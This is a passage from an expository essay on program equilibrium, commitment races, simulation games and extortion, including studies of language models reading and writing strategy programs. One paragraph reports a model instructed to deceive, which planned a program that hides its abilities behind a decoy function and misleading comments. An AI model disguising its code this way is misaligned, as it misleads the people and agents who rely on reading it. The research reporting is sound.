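Oesterheld's program and FairBot also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's program will, so Löb's theorem applies as it did for two FairBots. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment, because Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates with a defector. Players can therefore cooperate without agreeing on a method in advance, unless one of them submits the copy-only program.

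### Similarity scores

Agents often can't read each other's full text. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, studied agents that see only a single number measuring how similar they are. Each agent has a rule that turns this number into a choice, such as "cooperate if the similarity is at least 90%". The paper proves that such rules can support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

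Whether a rule works depends on how well the score distinguishes defectors from honest agents. Suppose two honest agents with the 90% rule see a high enough score with probability *v*, and otherwise both defect. A disguised defector, which imitates an honest agent but always defects, gets a high enough score with probability *w*. Two honest agents average 1 + 2*v* each, while a disguised defector averages 1 + 4*w* against an honest one. The disguise therefore gives no advantage if *v* is at least twice *w*. Gauthier's constrained maximizers needed the same ratio of 2 when nearly everyone was constrained.

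A similarity score that covers the whole agent may be a poor guide to one decision. Someone could copy a million-line program and change only the line that decides whether to cooperate. The two texts would be almost identical, but a score based only on how the programs choose in prisoner's dilemmas would be much more likely to reveal the difference.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general limit. If each player can make her program choose differently without changing what the other observes, the only definite outcomes that can be stable are those of the ordinary game, in which nobody observes anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on a few cases can leave this kind of freedom to change it. A customer who tests the bookseller's program on a few orders, for example, won't notice if the bookseller changes how it treats all the others. Tests can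 support a commitment only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real occasion.

They also measured how much players need to observe. In their simulations, players chose among eight programs, and each program received partial information about which one it faced. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would want to cooperate with. When programs required 80% confidence and the information was about opponents' behavior, removing 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity left mutual defection as the outcome of every equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required 50% confidence could cooperate after removing 14% of the uncertainty, while programs that required certainty had to identify their opponents exactly.

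These thresholds depend on which eight programs were available and on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared when programs could observe a great deal, but there was no longer a single threshold.

When the eight programs could read each other completely, both players submitted FairBot at least one time in nine in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Most simulated populations ended up as a mixture of FairBot and more trusting programs, including one that always cooperates. Any defector could exploit a population of only unconditional cooperators.

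### Complicated agents and short rules

FairBot may be unable to verify that a complicated program will cooperate, even when the program always cooperates. For example, a program that cooperates unless the trillionth digit of π is a 7 always makes the same choice, but a proof of which one may be nearly as long as the calculation of that digit. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of increasingly slow variants of FairBot. Any program in FairBot's family that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to cooperate with sufficiently slow variants, although both sides would gain by cooperating.

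Oesterheld's program doesn't need to analyze the other program's code, so obscure code isn't a problem if it runs quickly. But if two such programs each do an hour of other work before choosing, a chain of ten runs takes ten hours. If the umpire sets a deadline, it may pass before either program chooses.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks are too opaque for other agents to use their texts in this way. A network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, and very different sets of numbers can produce the same behaviour. Giving one network's numbers to another as input would take a very large amount of computation, and it isn't clear what the second network could learn from them. The researchers propose that agents instead act through readable programs and use language models to interpret each other's programs.

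An agent can do something similar for a single decision. Even if nobody can analyse the bookseller's mind, she can instruct an auction house to accept the first offer of at least $4 for the atlas. A customer can then predict what will happen to his offer by reading that one-line instruction. The bookseller has in effect moved part of her decision procedure out of her head to where others can inspect it.

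This works only if the rule actually makes the decision. The umpire guarantees this in a program game, though Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their perfectly reliable exchange of program texts is artificial. If the bookseller can call the auction house and cancel her instruction, the customer has to judge her character after all. The house buyer's bet had the same weakness, because the third party could release him from it. A short rule also makes little allowance for unexpected events. The auction house will sell the atlas for $4 today even if a collector would have paid $400 for it tomorrow.

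### Language models that read and write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what a program will do by reading its code. They used 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaging 76 lines each. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all of the first ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed the comments and the programs' names so that the models couldn't rely on names such as "Tit for Tat". In a harder version, they also replaced nearly every other name in the code with a meaningless string.

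| Model | Original text | Program names hidden | Nearly all names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Newer models would probably do better. If a program judged both cooperators and defectors with 88% accuracy, and two programs' mistakes were independent, Gauthier's ratio would be about 6.5. A program would then do better by being constrained once about a tenth of all programs were constrained. At 84% accuracy, about a sixth would have to be. But the models' overall accuracy doesn't show whether they judged both kinds of program equally well. It is also easier to predict how a program treats an unconditional cooperator than how it will treat a program that is reading it. And scrambling the names left the logic intact, but a programmer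 who wanted to deceive readers could disguise the logic too.

In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players over ten rounds, revising each after seeing the other's previous program. They told some players to maximize their payoff, others to do so cooperatively, and others to deceive where it helped. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the model's plan for one program was to hide its ability to look ahead, using a decoy function with a harmless name and comments that described the program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The players told to deceive didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

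Programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler over the ten rounds. The model settled on variants of tit for tat, and the programs relied less on reading each other's text and more on past moves. This suggests that a short rule can be enough when players meet repeatedly, although programs for the coin game became more complicated.

The researchers also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the two sides coordinate. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, 85.5% of all moves were cooperative. After both programs cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But similarity may not explain this, because the instructions recommended considering cooperation at first and suggested tit for tat as a fallback. Two programs that play tit for tat will cooperate throughout even if neither examines the other's text. A single round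 would be a better test, because the programs would have no past moves to copy.

Language models can also write proofs about programs. Duclaux and colleagues had models write most of a 159,000-line set of proofs about FairBot and similar programs in about two months. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified every step, so nobody had to trust the models. A complicated agent could likewise submit a short program with a proof of how it will behave, and the other side would only have to check the proof. But the programs in these proofs are only a few lines long, and nobody has yet proved anything comparable about a large neural network.

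## Who gains when one party can predict another?

FairBot does well because other programs can predict that it will cooperate with them, and those programs also gain from the prediction. But in some games, a party that predicts well does worse than one that can't predict at all.

### Chicken against a good predictor

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. If both go straight, they crash. A's payoff comes first:

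| | B goes straight | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| A swerves | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose B predicts what A will do, then swerves if she expects him to go straight and goes straight if she expects him to swerve. Her prediction is right with probability *p*, whatever A does. If A goes straight, he gets 1 when she is right and −10 when she is wrong, an average of 11*p* − 10. If he swerves, he gets −1 when she is right and 0 when she is wrong, an average of −*p*. Going straight is better for A when 11*p* − 10 > −*p*, or *p* > 5/6.

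If B predicts A's move correctly 80% of the time, A does better by swerving, and B averages 0.8. At 90%, A does better by going straight, and B's average falls to −1.9. Even with perfect accuracy, B averages only −1. At 90%, she could also get −1 by ignoring her predictions and always swerving, but A would still win.

The threshold corresponds to a prediction gap of 2/3, far more than Newcomb's problem requires, because a crash is so bad. If B has already made her prediction, only an evidential or functional agent will reason this way. A causal agent goes straight only if he thinks B is less than 10% likely to go straight. But if he can settle how he will drive before B studies him, he too has a reason to become someone who goes straight.

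*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a similar game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a person, and the other is a program that can simulate her perfectly. She knows little about the program except that it predicts well, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1.

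In a smaller version, each player claims $1 or $2, and neither gets anything if the claims total more than $3. Claiming $2 instead of a guaranteed $1 gains a dollar if the opponent predicts it and claims $1, and loses a dollar otherwise. Claiming $2 is therefore better on average if the opponent predicts correctly more than half the time.

One reader pointed out that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver at chicken. A driver who wants this advantage must convince the other driver that he is equally unresponsive, which is hard to do if he can in fact respond.

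### When the agent simulates the predictor

In 2011 Slepnev also formalized "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher had described. Suppose the agent can do a billion steps of calculation before choosing, the predictor can do only a million, and each has the other's program. The agent runs the predictor's program to find out whether the opaque box is full. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

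The predictor can't run the agent's billion steps, but it can follow this short argument about what the agent will do. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque one empty. The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have got $1 million.

A causal agent would have taken both boxes anyway. The problem affects agents designed to take only one, such as those that compare what they can prove about each act. Once such an agent has worked out the prediction, it can prove that the prediction is the same whichever act it supposes it will perform.

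The result also depends on whether the agent can trust the predictor. Suppose the predictor searches without limit for a proof in Peano arithmetic of what the agent will do. The agent searches only up to a limit, but it uses standard set theory, which can prove that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. Because the agent knows that any prediction will be correct, it can prove that taking one box yields the million, so it takes one box.

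Suppose the predictor has the limited search in set theory and the agent has the unlimited search in Peano arithmetic. The agent can repeat the predictor's search, but it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable, so it treats the prediction as a fact unrelated to its choice and takes both boxes.

One proposed fix is for the agent to choose a policy before it has thought long enough to know the prediction. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) applies this idea to agents that use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Early on, the agent is unsure what the predictor will do, so it can believe that the prediction will agree with its policy, and a policy of taking one box looks best. *Predictable Exploration* describes how the agent can then think longer and use the results in whatever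 way its policy allows, so it can still use its computing power where being predictable doesn't matter.

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. It is also unclear when the agent should choose its policy, because its probabilities may be chaotic if it chooses too early, and it may already know the prediction if it waits too long.

Nesov proposed using the diagonal step, in which an agent does the opposite of what it finds has been predicted. In his version, the weak predictor fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box. The agent first runs a short search for what the predictor will conclude, and takes both boxes if the search shows that the predictor will expect it to take only one. A predictor that reasons correctly therefore can't reach that conclusion in a way the short search would find.

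The agent therefore does not know the prediction during the short search. Nesov hopes that it will meanwhile prove that the predictor will expect one box if the agent takes one. The agent can then take one box immediately, without using the computing power it would need to simulate the predictor. Because this decision takes so little calculation, the weak predictor may be able to foresee it.

Two of Nesov's readers doubted that this would work, since the predictor might foresee that the agent will take both boxes. One of them, Wei Dai, also asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to keep itself ignorant about. Nesov replied that it might try to stay ignorant about everything, provided it could still tell what would follow from each of its acts. He didn't prove that the agent would take one box or that the predictor would expect it to.

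If the agent and the predictor meet repeatedly and the predictor learns from experience, an agent that cares enough about later rounds has an ordinary reason to take one box in every round but the last.

### Races to commit

Both repairs require the agent to settle what it will do before it learns too much about the other party. In a game of chicken, a driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight can do no better than swerve, so each driver wants to commit before looking. Theorists call this a commitment race, and if both drivers commit this way, they may crash.

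The race to commit is itself a game of chicken. A driver who commits to going straight gets 1 if the other waits and −10 if the other also commits. If both wait and then agree to swerve, each gets 0. Committing is therefore better only if the chance that the other driver commits is less than 10%. Drivers also have a reason to hurry, because one who stops to consider which commitment would be best may be too late to make it.

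A common reply is that commitments can be conditional. Each driver could bind himself to swerve if the other has made the same commitment, and otherwise to go straight. If both can read the commitments, both swerve. But if one driver wrote his condition slightly differently, or had already bound himself to go straight, they would crash. The copy-only program achieves cooperation in the same way and has the same weakness.

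A driver whose opponent has already committed to going straight can soften his response by going straight only one time in ten and swerving otherwise. The opponent then averages −0.1, which is worse than the 0 he would get if both swerved. This removes the incentive to commit first, but only for opponents who foresee the policy. When an opponent commits anyway, the driver averages −1.9, compared with −1 if he always swerved.

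Conditional commitments can also make it more valuable to commit first. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. A player who commits to rock before the other chooses is certain to lose, but if she can commit to playing whatever beats the other's choice, she is certain to win. The paper proves that when two players make binding conditional commitments, committing first never gives a worse result than committing second, though with three players it sometimes does.

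Two conditional commitments may also be impossible to keep together. In matching pennies, Ruth could commit to choosing the same side as Sam while Sam commits to choosing the opposite side from Ruth. Harrenstein and colleagues exclude such conflicts by assuming that the players commit in a fixed order, but that order isn't guaranteed when players race to commit first.

In some games, players gain nothing by committing first. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on what other players have committed to. Programs on a blockchain can make such commitments. A game is unaffected if players reach the same results as they would without commitments, whatever order they commit in. This is true, for example, if all players have the same favourite outcome and would reach it without commitments.

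Suppose one player has a coin and another can destroy the world. Without commitments, the first player keeps the coin, because destroying the world afterwards would be pointless. If the second player can first commit to destroying the world unless she gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

Small differences in the rules can matter. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two systems that hold a buyer's payment until a seller delivers. In one, both parties leave deposits, and a program checks any disputed item against a fingerprint of the right one. The seller can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one and losing his deposit. The buyer does better by complying if the item is worth enough to him.

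The seller gains no money from this, so the attack works only if he will harm the buyer when it costs him nothing. In the other system, disputes go to an arbitrator who occasionally makes mistakes. A false dispute might then cost the seller money, and commitments no longer change the outcome.

A third party can sometimes defeat a threat by committing before the person making it. In one example, Ruth can threaten Sam only because Tom, if he commits last, would benefit from choosing the outcome that is worst for Sam. If Tom commits first, he can promise to choose something milder whenever Ruth makes that threat. Determining whether commitments affect a game is computationally very hard in general, but a fast method exists for two-player games in which both players see every move.

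### Paying to look

So far, prediction has been free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another and learn exactly what it will do. The other player can't tell whether it has been simulated.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let a company's AI system manage it. If the system cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to defect and keeps her money at home. Now suppose she can simulate it for $7,000.

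The company can't always be honest, because Alice would then stop paying to simulate its system, and the company would be tempted to cheat. In the equilibrium in which they do business, the system cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it. Simulation saves her $100,000 in 7% of cases, an average of $7,000, which is exactly what it costs. The company earns $25,000 from an honest system. It earns the same on average from one that cheats, which gains $150,000 in the one case in six where Alice doesn't simulate it.

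Alice gains $16,250 on average, and the company gains $25,000, so the simulated party benefits more. If simulation gets cheaper, the company cheats less, because a lower rate of cheating is then enough to make simulation worth its cost, and Alice doesn't simulate more often. If simulation costs more than $20,000, Alice can no longer profit, and she keeps her money. Even with cheap simulation, another equilibrium remains in which she expects so much cheating that she doesn't simulate.

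Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which the only obstacle to cooperation is distrust of the player who might be simulated. Under a few technical conditions, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, the game has an equilibrium in which both players do better than in any equilibrium without simulation.

In other games, simulation can harm the player who uses it. Suppose Ruth chooses a row and Sam chooses a column, and her payoff comes first:

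| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for Sam whatever Ruth does, so he chooses it. She replies with Down and gets 2. But if Sam knows that Ruth will simulate him before making her own choice, he can choose Right. She then does best by choosing Up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Free simulation creates this second equilibrium, and if someone paid her to simulate him, it would be the only equilibrium. Ruth would be better off if Sam knew that she couldn't simulate him.

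Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose two business partners could each make 100. One protects his share with a four-letter password. The other has little chance of guessing it and would go to prison for trying. If she could easily simulate his choice of password, she would steal the money. He would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so both would get nothing.

### When the simulated player tosses a coin

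An agent with a private source of randomness can limit even a perfect simulator to learning the probability of each choice, rather than the choice itself. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this case.

In their example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes her money. She can first simulate the robot for $2,000. If it always cooperated, Bob would be tempted to make it cooperate only 99% of the time, because Alice would still lend to it after seeing this. He could go as low as 85% before her expected gain no longer covered the cost of simulation.

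But once she has simulated the robot, she has spent the $2,000 whether or not she lends, so she will lend whenever she doesn't expect to lose money on the loan itself. Bob can therefore reduce the robot's cooperation to about 83.3%, where the loan earns her nothing on average. Alice foresees this and doesn't pay to simulate. She also can't trust Bob blindly, so she doesn't lend, just as if simulation had been impossible. The paper proves that this kind of simulation can't make both players better off in any game where the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting.

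Alice can avoid this result if she has a safer way to lend. Suppose she can put the money in a more secure bank, where she and Bob each gain only $10,000 if the robot cooperates and Bob can steal only $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't detect which arrangement she has chosen. She now prefers the full loan only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. At that rate, the full loan earns her about $5,900 before the cost of simulation, and earns Bob about $29,000. If he made the robot cooperate any less often, she would switch to the safer loan, and he would get only about $12,000.

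In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes makes the safer loan without simulating it first. If simulation is cheap enough, both players profit.

Unpredictable randomness can also help when cooperation depends on keeping a secret. The business partner could let a program choose his password at random. A simulation would then reveal how the program chooses but not the password, so the two could safely go into business.

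### Threats and refusals

A threat is a commitment aimed at someone the threatener expects to give in. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 not to press it. Suppose she will certainly press it if he refuses. If he pays with probability *y*, she gains 1,000*y* − 500(1 − *y*) on average, so the threat is profitable only if *y* is more than a third.

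The main argument for refusing is that if Alice can foresee that Bob won't pay, she has no reason to threaten him, because the threat would only cost her $500. Yielding may also cost Bob far more than $1,000, because other people may learn that he gives in.

If Bob is a causal agent who cares only about this encounter, he will pay whenever he thinks Alice is more than 10% likely to press the button. But if Alice is also a causal agent and nothing commits her to pressing it, she won't press it after Bob refuses, because doing so would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

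The argument for refusing assumes that Alice responds to Bob's policy. She may instead have bound herself before she knew anything about him. If Bob can see this, he knows that refusing will cost him $10,000, and he may decide to pay. But he may also have settled on refusing before he knew anything about her. The two are then in a commitment race, and *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious winner even if they can read each other's programs. It notes an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, as in the game of chicken, because the better predictor can see what the other has committed to.

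A threatener who doesn't study her targets still needs to know how people usually respond. Suppose one person in five would yield to Alice's demand. If she threatens people at random, she loses an average of $200 per threat. If she can recognize both those who would yield and those who would refuse with 80% accuracy, and threatens only those she expects to yield, half of her targets pay and she gains an average of $250 per threat. But she also misjudges one in five of the people who would refuse, and each of them loses $10,000. People who would refuse are therefore safest if she can't distinguish them from others and so makes no threats, or if she can predict them perfectly.

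Bob can also deter Alice by threatening to retaliate. Suppose he has a button that destroys $2,000 of her money at a cost of $1,000 to him, and she knows he will press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost her $2,500 instead of $500, so making the threat is worthwhile only if the chance that he will yield is more than 71%. Bob's threat protects him only if Alice believes it, and it makes the outcome worse for both if she presses her button anyway.

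Some people worry about threats made without any contact. They imagine a distant party that will harm people, or copies of them, unless they do what it wants, and that relies on them to work out the threat and the demand for themselves. To benefit, this party needs to expect a particular person to imagine it, identify its demand correctly and obey. Alice could learn about Bob by watching him or asking his friends, but a party too far away to observe someone can know that person only through general facts about people.

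This ignorance also weakens the person's reason to obey, which depends on how much less likely the harm is if she obeys than if she refuses. In Bob's case, the difference had to be more than 10 percentage points, since paying cost a tenth of what he could lose. A distant party that can neither observe nor predict her response can't make the harm depend on it, so the difference is close to zero.

The person can't tell whether obeying makes harm more or less likely, because she has no more evidence of a party that punishes refusal than of one that punishes obedience or demands the opposite. A believer in such threats may answer that even a tiny difference in likelihood matters if the harm is enormous, but the person still doesn't know which choice makes the harm less likely.

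The threat would be less far-fetched if the distant party used the same decision fragment as the person, because it could then predict her response by considering its own. But if it reasoned as an evidential agent would, it would also have a reason not to threaten anyone. Its decision to make a threat would be evidence that similar agents were making threats too, possibly against it.
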